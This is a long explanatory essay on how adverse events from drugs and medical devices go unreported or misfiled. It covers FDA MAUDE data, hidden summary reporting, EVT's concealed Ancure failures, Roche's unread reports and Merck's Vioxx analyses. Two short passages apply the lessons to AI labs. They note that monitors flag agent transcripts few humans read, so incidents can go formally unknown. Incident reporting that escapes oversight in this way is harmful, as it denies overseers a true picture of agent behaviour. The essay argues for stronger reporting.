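A report can arrive on time and still be missed because it is filed under the wrong category. On the FDA's form, the manufacturer classifies each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". A separate field records what happened to the patient, and the manufacturer also describes the event in its own words. These three entries may not agree, so a manufacturer can classify an event as a malfunction while describing the patient's death.

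For *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (2021), Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues used language-processing software to search report descriptions for phrases that suggest a death, then read samples by hand. They estimated that by April 2020 MAUDE contained more than 31,000 reports in which the patient had died but the reporter had chosen another category, or none. The category matters because the FDA reviews every report filed as a death but has far too many others to review them all.

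Some of these choices are defensible. A patient whose pump failed may have died of cancer a week later, and the company may have had good reason to think the failure irrelevant. But under the rule, the test is only whether the device *may* have contributed, and the company applies that test to its own product. The finding also affects the lateness figures, because Everhart and colleagues' count of 13,587 deaths would miss any that manufacturers had filed as something else.

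Lalani and colleagues could find the misfiled deaths only because the FDA publishes the descriptions. If it had published only a table of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, the misfiling would not have been visible.

### Estimating the reports that nobody sent

A misfiled report is still in the database, but researchers can find an unreported event only by checking a second source, usually hospital records. Suppose those records show 200 serious reactions to a drug, and the regulator has reports of only 12 of them. The other 188 went unreported, so the underreporting rate is 94%. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), the best-known review of the subject, found the same median rate across 37 studies from 12 countries. The median was lower, but still 85%, in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

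Multiplying every count in a database by about 17 on the basis of the 94% would be a mistake. The estimates came from different drugs and countries and varied a good deal, with a quarter of them below 82%. They also concern drugs and mostly measure how often doctors report, so they are not direct evidence of how often device makers do.

The second source is usually incomplete as well. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by measuring how much the two lists overlap. Suppose a search of hospital records finds 60 injuries, the manufacturer has reported 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The manufacturer has reported 20 of the hospital's 60, or a third. If it was just as likely to report the injuries that the hospital search missed, then its 50 reports are a third of the total, which is about 150. The two lists together contain 90 injuries, so an estimated 60 appear on neither. The weak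 point is the assumption that the manufacturer was equally likely to report the injuries the hospital search missed. A dramatic injury is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

Much of the underreporting happens before a manufacturer hears about an event. CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* cites a 2012 federal report which found that hospitals' incident systems contained only about 14% of the adverse events that a sample of Medicare patients had suffered. Those events included every kind of harm in hospital, most of it probably unrelated to devices, but a hospital that has not recorded an event is unlikely to tell a manufacturer about it.

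Surveys of doctors and nurses also suggest that many adverse events go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies from several settings and found that about 45% of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between studies, and the two percentages don't come from quite the same people. They probably also make reporting look more complete than it is, since someone who saw ten failures and reported one counts as having reported.

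A manufacturer may file few reports because its product is safe, because clinicians rarely complain, or because the company has not passed the complaints on. The number of reports is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and it usually takes an employee or an inspector to uncover deliberate concealment.

### The reports the FDA kept out of MAUDE

For about two decades, the number of reports could also be low because the FDA had agreed to accept summaries of some problems. In the 1990s, thousands of device reports were arriving each month, and about 15 people had to review them. Many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing", the former FDA official Larry Kessler recalled in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Kessler proposed letting manufacturers of certain devices apply for an exemption from reporting well-understood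 problems individually. They would instead send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or sudden increases. The FDA began the scheme, called alternative summary reporting, in 1997.

This was a reasonable way to use scarce staff, and the drug rule already did something similar by letting companies put known side effects in periodic reports. But the spreadsheets went into a database that only the FDA could open. The agency published the list of exempt devices at first and later stopped. Deaths still had to appear in MAUDE, but the exemptions covered serious injuries as well as malfunctions. By 2019 the FDA had granted 108 exemptions.

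Most reports of surgical stapler malfunctions went to the hidden database, where the public could no longer see them. A stapler cuts and seals tissue, and if it cuts a large blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 of malfunctions. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The survey was a crude count, but it was independent of MAUDE and enough to show that MAUDE was missing malfunctions.

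The exemption also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, which owned the leading stapler maker, told KFF Health News it had used exemptions for staplers until July 2017. Its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not used them. A surgeon comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen Ethicon's reports of stapler problems but missed many of Medtronic's. A former device company manager said sales representatives could print out the public reports and leave out the rest.

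Very few people knew enough about the scheme to object. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA in 2016 and 2017, said he had never heard of it, and neither had the device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on equipment safety. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager, thought the agency was giving away its authority over manufacturers.

KFF Health News also found other exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs of women with prolapse, could file one "injury" in MAUDE and attach a spreadsheet with as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Some makers of heart devices could summarise deaths they had learned about from a patient registry, and one such filing covered 347 deaths. The companies argued mainly that individual reports would duplicate existing ones, but anyone counting reports in MAUDE would have counted each of these filings as a single report.

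The investigation appeared in March 2019, and in June the FDA ended the scheme and revoked the last 13 exemptions. Jeff Shuren, who then ran the agency's device centre, defended the scheme's original purpose in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He wrote that the summaries had let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks, and that the devices' labels often described the exempted problems already. Since 2017 manufacturers had also had to file a public "companion" report with the total number of events in each summary. This is a fair answer to the charge that the FDA did not know about the failures. But it does not help a surgeon who wanted to know how often a particular stapler jammed, and the public had to trust FDA reviewers to spot every problem without anyone checking them.

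The agency then released the old spreadsheets. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* puts the total at over 6 million events. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that summary reports had hidden more than 350,000 apparent injuries from breast implants alone.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

After Medtronic's exemption ended, its public reports about surgical staples (the staples themselves, as distinct from the staplers) rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. It is unlikely that staples had become eleven times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

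reports = devices in use × chance of an event per device × share of events reported

MAUDE contains reports, but not the number of devices in use or the share of events that companies report. Suppose company A has a million glucose monitors in use and 1,000 reports in MAUDE, while company B has 20,000 in use and 200 reports. A has five times as many reports, but B has ten times as many per monitor (1% against 0.1%). Comparing reports per monitor assumes that both companies report the same share of events. If A reports 5% and B reports 50%, their estimated failure rates are both 2%, and B looks worse per monitor only because it reports more diligently.

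Medical Device Network made the same point about real glucose monitors, which get many failure reports partly because about a tenth of Americans have diabetes. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lets anyone rank device problems by number of reports. In its data, last updated in October 2026, inaccurate readings came first with about 250,000 reports, and implants that failed to fuse with the bone second with about 162,000. A manufacturer can use those counts to see where complaints are concentrated, but a patient deciding whether to have a dental implant would need to know how many people had one without trouble.

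Trends over time have the same problem. The FDA's files contain about 1.05 million device records for 2018 and 2.89 million for 2025. More people were using devices, particularly ones that generate many reports, and the end of the summary exemptions moved some reports into public view. Devices may also have become less reliable. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using MAUDE alone, and its reports are useful mainly as a warning that something deserves a closer look. To measure the rate of harm, they need active surveillance, which involves following a known group of patients and searching their records.

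### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the FDA issued new guidance on safety reports from clinical trials of drugs. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, a company must now have a systematic process for reviewing serious events as they accumulate across its whole development programme. This is sound, because nobody would notice an imbalance between groups by judging each case separately. One heart attack in a trial may be chance, but eight in the treatment group and one in the placebo group probably are not.

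In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for adverse event reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace seven older databases that together took in about six million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports as they arrive, whereas the old drug database was updated quarterly. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but in July its device data page still described the move as upcoming. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its briefing for manufacturers *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), expects the platform to make device reports from as far back as 1986 searchable.

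Morgan Lewis notes that the companies' reporting duties have not changed. AEMS shortens only the last step, between the FDA and the public. If a manufacturer takes seven months to send a report, the public still waits at least seven months to see it.

Summary reporting has also continued since 2019, when an FDA announcement implied it was ending. That year the agency kept a newer scheme that lets makers of eligible devices publish quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries. Manufacturers can still ask for other exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study published in *The BMJ* in November, which found that the FDA had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, and that companies had come to rely more on summary reporting.

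Many of the summaries contained little information. In 38% of them, the manufacturer entered "insufficient information" as the device problem, and 57% described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. The latter can be correct, since a patient may react badly to an implant that works as designed, but it gives a reviewer little to investigate. The clearest error was that 11% of summaries wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. This is a small number compared with the two million reports a year, but it could matter a great deal for any single device whose failures it hid.

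A similar rule for labs would have to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. Under the FDA's definition, it is an employee's knowledge. Because a person reads only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, the company could be formally unaware of nearly everything those monitors had flagged. A lab should also publish a description of each incident along with its category, so that outsiders can find the misfiled ones. Its incident counts would mean little without the amount of work its agents did and an estimate of how many incidents it missed.

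## Unreported complaints found by employees and by inspectors

Everhart and colleagues could measure how late the reports were only because the companies eventually sent them. EndoVascular Technologies, a California device maker, and Roche, the Swiss drug company, each held thousands of records of possible harm that regulators had never received. EndoVascular Technologies hid its records until employees exposed it. Roche had not assessed its records, and inspectors found them during a routine visit.

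### Ancure

EndoVascular Technologies (EVT), a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, made the Ancure system for treating abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are weak, bulging sections of the aorta in the abdomen. The surgeon used a set of catheters, called the delivery system, to place a graft inside the aorta, and then withdrew the catheters. Sometimes the delivery system got stuck inside the patient. The surgeon might then have to switch to open surgery, cutting into the abdomen and aorta to remove it and repair the aneurysm.

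When the FDA approved Ancure in September 1999, it required a company sales representative to attend every operation. EVT therefore knew far more about its device's failures than most manufacturers do. A pump maker, for example, usually hears about a failure only if a nurse or hospital mentions it. EVT repeatedly tabulated the failures and sent the results to its officials.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003) summarised the charges when EVT pleaded guilty. The company had sold 7,632 Ancure devices by March 2001, when it took the product off the market. It had filed 172 reports with the FDA and failed to file another 2,628, including reports of 12 deaths and 57 emergency conversions to open surgery. It had reported about 6% of the events it should have. An FDA reviewer who divided reports by sales would have found about 2 events per 100 devices, when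 the true figure was about 37.

Sales representatives also tried to avoid conversions, which EVT had to report. One of them had helped devise a way to free a stuck delivery system, in which the surgeon broke the handle and pulled the catheters out one at a time. Neither the surgeons nor the representatives who talked them through it during operations had training in this technique. After a patient died in a case where the surgeon had used it, a group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA. The company did not, and its representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons.

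In July 2000 an FDA inspector visited EVT's headquarters and asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company gave him a list of 55, though it knew there had been hundreds. He relied on the company to supply the list, and checking the 55 complaints for accuracy might well have found nothing wrong.

The inspector could easily have checked whether the reports were complete by picking ten operations at random from the sales records, reading what the sales representative had written about each, and looking for a matching report at the FDA. If each missing report came from a different operation, about 34% of operations had one, so the chance of finding none in a sample of ten would be 0.66^10, or less than 2%. But the sample would almost certainly have included none of the 12 unreported deaths, because these occurred in fewer than two operations in a thousand. A small random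 sample can reveal widespread underreporting, but an inspector has to search the whole file to find rare and severe events.

### The employees' letter and the guilty plea

EVT's employees tried to raise the problem internally before anyone wrote to the FDA. According to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, about a dozen of them met early in 2000, and an engineer then emailed a superior to propose that the company thoroughly test the handle-breaking technique and report the problem to the FDA. The company did some testing but did not report the technique.

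In October 2000, three months after the inspection, seven employees wrote an anonymous letter. Accounts differ about where they sent it. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes a letter to the FDA, while *Engineering Ethics* says they wrote to Guidant's chief compliance officer. FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* traces the case to two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office. The employees may have written to both the company and the agency. In any case, the FDA learned from insiders about unreported complaints that its own inspector had missed.

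EVT then authorised an investigation, which concluded that some of the employees' complaints were accurate and that the company was significantly out of compliance with FDA rules. On 23 March 2001, five months after the letter, EVT told the FDA that it had failed to file 2,623 reports, five fewer than it later admitted in court. If sales were steady, EVT sold about 2,000 devices in those five months.

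EVT pleaded guilty in June 2003 to ten felonies, nine for selling a misbranded device and one for the false list of complaints. It paid a total of $92.4 million. *Engineering Ethics* lists the criminal penalties as a $32.5 million fine and $10.9 million in forfeited profits. The remaining $49 million settled claims that Medicare and other government programmes had paid for the devices. Ancure had gone back on sale in August 2001 with new warnings and instructions, but Guidant discontinued it soon after the plea. According to BioWorld, the company said the lawsuits that followed would have no material impact on its operations.

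A large settlement over false statements did not stop the parent company, Guidant, from making another one to the same regulator two months later. Guidant signed a corporate integrity agreement with the government, under which EVT would concentrate on complaint handling and device reporting, as AuntMinnie's *Guidant and OIG reach agreement* (2003) reported on 1 July. In August, Guidant falsely told the FDA that a change to one of its heart defibrillators did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The company had learned in 2002 that the model could short-circuit and fail to deliver a lifesaving shock, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). Guidant eventually pleaded guilty in that case too and agreed to pay more than $296 million, as the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty* records. The defibrillators were a different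 product, and the integrity agreement may have worked well inside EVT.

### Roche's unread reports

Roche's missing reports came from Access Solutions, a programme run by its American affiliate, Genentech, to help doctors and patients with insurance coverage and funding for Genentech medicines. Genentech and its contractors sometimes heard about side effects while dealing with patients and clinics about payment and deliveries. The programme also recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed their insurance reimbursement and had to know when to stop shipping medicine. A drug-safety department would have had to ask whether the medicine might have contributed to the death.

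In early 2012 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) carried out a routine inspection at Roche's British headquarters. That June the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation across the EU, announced the findings. Roche had identified about 80,000 reports from the programme, including 15,161 reports of deaths, that nobody had evaluated to decide whether they were suspected adverse reactions. The inspection also found problems with how Roche handled around 23,000 suspected reactions in its ordinary reporting systems and around 600 from clinical trials.

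The fullest public account of how this happened is Carr's (2014) High Court judgment in a later dispute, *Roche v SOS for Health*. The MHRA had found that Genentech and McKesson, one of the contractors, received reports of adverse events and did not pass them on. Wise (2012), in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*, adds that the reports were missing from Roche's global safety database, so staff who searched it for problems with a medicine would have found nothing from the programme.

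The 15,161 deaths are less alarming than they sound because many of the medicines treated cancer, so many patients would have died whatever they took, and doctors may already have reported some of the deaths to regulators. The total number of unreported events was also uncertain. Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*, a Reuters story from 2013, quotes a Roche spokesman who said it had come down from 80,000 to around 23,000. The EMA had given the 23,000 figure a year earlier for the separate problem in Roche's ordinary systems, so the spokesman may have been counting something different.

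In mid-2013, more than a year after the inspection, Roche told the EMA that Genentech had discovered about 1.2 million additional records from Access Solutions, which might also contain safety data. Regulators still depended on the company to tell them how many records there were to review.

The European Medicines Agency finished its review in November 2013. The review covered 19 medicines approved across the EU and many others approved nationally, and the agency reported no important new safety concerns and no change in the balance of benefits and risks. This is good evidence that the missing reports had not concealed a disaster, but weaker evidence that the medicines had no undiscovered problems, because a reviewer may learn very little about the cause of a death from a note that doesn't describe the circumstances.

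### Inspecting the whole reporting system

The inspection at Roche came from a European approach in which regulators inspect a company's reporting system itself. A company selling a medicine must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of a medicine's adverse effects. Under the UK's *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*, this person must live and work in the UK or the European Economic Area and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety system. Regulators therefore always have a particular person to question, who cannot say that another department is responsible for safety reporting.

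The company must also keep a master file that describes the system, including where its staff collect reports, assess them and enter them in the safety database. An inspector can check whether staff actually handle reports as the file describes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) changed the rules so that, from February 2026, the file has to record only major or critical departures from the company's procedures, until the company resolves them. The Commission wanted to cut paperwork, but the company decides which departures are major, so an inspector may have to look elsewhere for a run of small failures.

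The MHRA has carried out statutory inspections of these systems since 2003, and under its guidance on good pharmacovigilance practice, an inspection may include a company's partners and service providers. According to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2018–19, it chooses companies by risk, taking account of new products, complicated systems, the use of contractors and past compliance. Inspectors grade their findings as critical, major or minor, and they made three critical findings at Roche. They can grade a finding as critical because it poses a potential risk to public health, without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

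Other companies had serious problems too. GMP Compliance's *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published* reports that 48 inspections in 2014–15 produced 27 critical and 169 major findings. These companies are not a fair sample of the industry, since the MHRA targets its inspections where it expects problems. It also conducts few inspections, with 32 in 2021–22.

A system inspection is more likely than a request for complaints to find unreported ones because it starts from the ways news of harm could reach a company. An inspector can ask who talks to patients, what those people write down and where the notes go. Those questions can lead an inspector to an insurance helpline as readily as to a complaints department, but the inspector has to think to ask them. Access Solutions had existed since 1997, and the MHRA had been inspecting safety systems for nearly nine years before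 the reports came to light.

Roche had a responsible person, Peter De Veene, who had taken over the post in June 2011, but that did not prevent the problem either. Someone in that post can answer only for the sources of reports they know about, and a master file can leave out a source that its writers never thought of as safety work.

The law on contractors was also unclear. Roche argued in the High Court that only the company holding a medicine's authorisation had the duty to report, so it could not be at fault for information that stayed with one of Genentech's service providers. Mrs Justice Carr thought the point arguable and left it for the Commission to decide. The 2025 regulation has since resolved much of this uncertainty. It requires companies' contracts for safety work to state how the contractor will pass on safety data, and to oblige the contractor to accept audits and inspections.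 Regulators may inspect the contractor even if the contract does not provide for it.

### No fine for Roche

The EMA opened a penalty procedure against Roche in October 2012, at the Commission's request. It was the first under an EU regulation that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover in the EU. The EMA sent its report to the Commission in April 2014. The Commission returned the file in July 2015 for more work on the facts, and the EMA sent a second report a year later. The Commission closed the case "without penalty" on 15 December 2017.

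Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, quotes the Commission's reasons for not fining Roche. The company had accepted the findings and corrected the failures, and the unread information had not changed the assessment of any medicine, so there was "no actual risk to public health or patient safety". The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), welcomed the decision as a sign that the Commission cared more about compliance than punishment. The French drug bulletin Prescrire was scathing in *Drug companies' impunity from EU authorities* (2019), which put the fine Roche had avoided at nearly $700 million.

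Prescrire partly blamed the regulation, which it said permits a fine only if the failure has substantial consequences for public health and the company refuses to cooperate. The text that Carr quotes is less restrictive. It covers failures that *may* have significant public health implications or affect more than one member state, and it makes cooperation a factor for the Commission to weigh. The Commission probably could have fined Roche but chose not to.

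The Commission's reasoning is weakest where it relies on the reports having turned out to be harmless, because Roche could not have known that before anyone read them. If companies escape a fine whenever their unread reports prove unimportant, they have less reason to read them promptly. The best argument for leniency is that regulators needed Roche's help. Genentech found the additional 1.2 million records, and Roche told the EMA about them. A company that expected a large fine for every new discovery might not search so hard.

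Roche sued over the MHRA's inspection of late 2013. The MHRA had returned to check the company's fixes, and it passed the results to the EMA for use in the penalty case. De Veene and a colleague testified that they would have called in lawyers and answered more guardedly if they had known the inspection's full purpose. Roche was usually open with inspectors and often accepted their findings without argument. Carr dismissed the claim, partly because the inspectors had said at the outset that their findings might be used in the penalty case, and partly because Roche never identified anything it would have withheld. Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015) reports that the Court of Appeal also found the inspection lawful. Still, the testimony suggests that staff may tell inspectors less once their answers can lead to a fine.

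### Which check would have caught which failure

Genentech's employees would probably never have written a letter like the one from EVT's employees. The seven at EVT knew that the device was failing and that the company was concealing it. At Genentech, someone handling an insurance query might know that one patient had died, while Roche's drug-safety staff knew the reporting rules. Possibly nobody knew both, in which case nobody could have recognised the failure to report and exposed it.

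An inspection of the whole system would have had a fair chance of catching EVT. A company that hands over a false list might also write a false master file, but EVT could not easily have hidden its sales representatives, because the FDA had required them to attend every operation. An inspector who asked what the representatives wrote down after each operation would have been close to the tables that EVT's officials were reading. The inspector would then have needed to choose which records to see, because a selection made by EVT might have been as misleading as its list of 55.

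A regulator cannot tell from missing reports alone whether a company hid them or forgot them, so investigators have to establish who knew what. At EVT, the circulated tables and the false list showed that the company had hidden reports. There is less public evidence about Roche. A spokesman told Chemistry World that the failure was not intentional, and in July 2012 the MHRA decided not to refer its findings for a possible criminal investigation. Both are consistent with negligence. But the penalty procedure was confidential, as the European Medicines Agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* explains, so outsiders cannot read the evidence the Commission considered.

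A company can also benefit from negligence, because if it never assesses the records that might contain bad news, it has nothing to report and nobody has to lie. Before July 2012, as Carr notes, EU rules did not require a company to seek the missing details when a report was incomplete. The rules now do, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from not asking.

### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

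The seven EVT employees protected themselves by staying anonymous. Their evidence was still useful even though they were anonymous at first, and the FBI credited much of the investigation's success to their first-hand accounts. But the protection was imperfect, because only about a dozen people had attended the meeting earlier that year, and a manager who wanted to find out who wrote the letter would have had few suspects.

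American law also offers a financial reward. Under the False Claims Act, a private citizen can sue a company for defrauding the government and receive part of what the government recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. An employee fired for pursuing such a case can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

The FDA describes one such lawsuit against Dentsply, then the world's largest maker of dental devices. From late 1994 until about 2000, Dentsply made a dental cement that dentists linked to fractured teeth and cracked crowns. The company received their complaints but filed no reports on these injuries. The government could treat this as fraud because the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense had bought the cement under contracts that required compliance with FDA rules. Dentsply paid $600,000 in March 2003 to resolve the claims. At the usual rates, the person who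 sued would have received between $90,000 and $180,000, a small sum for someone who might be risking a career.

The reward depends on how much the government paid for the product, so it can be very poorly matched to the danger. Someone who reveals a lethal fault in a device that no public programme has bought may get nothing. A whistleblower also has to file a lawsuit to claim a share. A letter to the FDA does not count, so the EVT employees' anonymous letter, though safer than a lawsuit, gave them no right to a reward.

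Speaking up may also take a long time to have any effect. EVT's staff had raised the handle-breaking technique with a superior months before the anonymous letter, and the company's full admission came more than a year after the engineer's memo. The employees who knew most about the problems could not file the reports themselves.

The few people at an AI lab who run the systems that monitor its agents are the most likely to know that an incident report is incomplete, because they can compare it with the full set of alerts. They could tell a manager, an outside evaluator or a regulator, but how safely they could do so depends on the whistleblower law that covers them. An engineer who saw only one incident might be no more able to tell whether it had been reported than someone at Genentech who had heard of one death, unless the lab let its staff see which incidents it had reported.

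## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

EndoVascular Technologies misled an inspector by giving him a false list of complaints. A company that runs a clinical trial can mislead people even with true figures, because it chooses which patients, events and dates to count. The best-documented example is the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. Lawsuits over the drug made many of Merck's internal documents public, so researchers could compare what the company knew with what it published.

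### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Merck developed rofecoxib to avoid this, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. To measure the benefit, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, the two worked about equally well against arthritis, and rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel damage. But more patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen.

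The trial report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, gave heart attack rates of 0.4% for rofecoxib (17 heart attacks) and 0.1% for naproxen (4). Merck had counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000, but stomach problems up to 9 March. The report left out three more patients taking rofecoxib who had heart attacks after the February cutoff, and including them would have made the count 20 to 4.

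The three missing heart attacks undermined one of the published report's reassurances. According to the report, the difference in heart attacks was significant only among patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin, which the trial did not allow. None of the three patients belonged to that group, and including their heart attacks made the difference significant among the other patients too. A doctor who read the published version could reasonably have gone on prescribing rofecoxib to anyone without heart disease.

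VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The VIGOR paper offered a second reassurance, that naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does. This was plausible, since naproxen and aspirin both make blood less likely to clot. But if rofecoxib caused no heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of them (leaving 4 where there would have been 20), and even aspirin prevents fewer than half. The 80% is a rough estimate because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, so VIGOR alone could not settle the question.

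Merck tested rofecoxib against a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the colon. The trial's safety board found significantly more heart problems among patients taking the drug and recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, as Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT*.

By then over 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, published in March 2026, reports that the colon trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and that this could mean 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes every user faced the same risk as trial volunteers who took the drug for up to three years. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medical journals, cites an estimate of up to 120,000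 for the United States.

### Merck's defence

Merck answered that the three later heart attacks did not belong in the analysis because it had set the February cutoff in advance, and that including them would not have changed the report's conclusions. It also pointed out that it had told the FDA about them.

If Merck did fix the date beforehand, it cannot have chosen the date to exclude those patients. But the plan still counted the drug's benefits for a month longer than its harms, and the journal's readers did not know that. The journal published an expression of concern in December 2005 and reaffirmed it the next year. Its editors objected to the unequal dates and noted that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors could have disclosed both facts in a sentence or two.

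Telling the FDA was also less of a safeguard than it might seem. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, describes a 2002 analysis that used unpublished FDA data from VIGOR and found a significant increase in serious clotting events among patients taking rofecoxib. The FDA therefore had information that prescribing doctors lacked. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA had two internal reports on possible heart problems in 2001 but required only that Merck add precautions to the label.

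Outside authors did not always provide an independent check either. The published article on another rofecoxib trial, ADVANTAGE, left out the deaths of some participants. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that the company wrote the first draft and sent it to him to edit. When a reporter asked about one disputed death, Lisse said he had relied on the heart data Merck presented to him.

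### Two ways to count deaths

Merck also tested rofecoxib against a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from the lawsuits to compare two of the company's analyses of deaths in these trials.

In April 2001 Merck's internal analysis compared everyone assigned to rofecoxib with everyone assigned to the placebo, including patients who had stopped taking their pills. In that analysis, patients assigned to rofecoxib were about three times as likely to die. In July the company sent the FDA a safety update that counted only deaths during treatment or shortly after it. This gave a much less alarming difference of 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on the placebo.

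An intention-to-treat analysis of a drug trial counts what happens to every patient assigned to the drug, including those who stop taking it, while an on-treatment analysis leaves out what happens after they stop. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug and it makes 100 of them so ill that they stop. If ten of those 100 die two months later, the intention-to-treat analysis includes their deaths and the on-treatment analysis omits them.

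Neither method is dishonest. If a drug's side effects disappear as soon as patients stop taking it, an intention-to-treat analysis will dilute the harm by including the months after they stop. But when the two methods produce very different results for deaths, a regulator needs to see both. Merck maintained that it had disclosed the deaths properly and that their widely varying causes did not point to the drug. The variety of causes may be a good reason to doubt that rofecoxib caused all the deaths, but the FDA could have judged that argument better if it had seen the less favourable analysis.

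### Sponsored trials compared with other trials

Rofecoxib could be an unusually bad case. Lundh and colleagues (2017) examined whether manufacturers' trials generally favour the sponsor's product by combining studies that had compared industry-sponsored research with other research. Their review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, covered 75 such studies and more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

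Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. This tendency of manufacturer-funded studies to favour the manufacturer's product is called sponsorship bias.

The evidence on harms is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier version of the review, which found sponsored studies less likely to report harm. In the 2017 version, sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to have favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the data were consistent with no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

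Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard tests of quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. An auditor who checked only how carefully a company ran its trial might therefore find nothing wrong. Much of the bias probably comes from the choice of what to test and what to publish.

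### How a company's choices can favour its product

The comparator is the treatment the other patients receive, and the company can choose one that is easy to beat. A new cholesterol drug at a high dose will usually outperform an old one at a low dose, even if the old drug would do as well at an equal dose. The reported result, that the new drug lowered cholesterol more, would be correct, but a hurried reader would conclude that it was the better drug.

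Companies also choose which outcomes their trials measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. Of these trials, 98% reported only surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol levels that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to measure, but a drug can improve one without helping the patient.

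A company that measures many outcomes can also emphasise whichever one looks best. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one outcome. If the company measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. The company can then publish an article that reports only the favourable outcome and leaves out the other nine, even though every number in the article is correct.

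The cutoff date mattered in a trial of celecoxib, a competitor of rofecoxib, as well as in VIGOR. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the published article concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than other painkillers after six months. When it was published, its authors already had data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage. The cutoff date matters most when an effect changes over time, and a company that has seen all the data can tell which date favors its drug.

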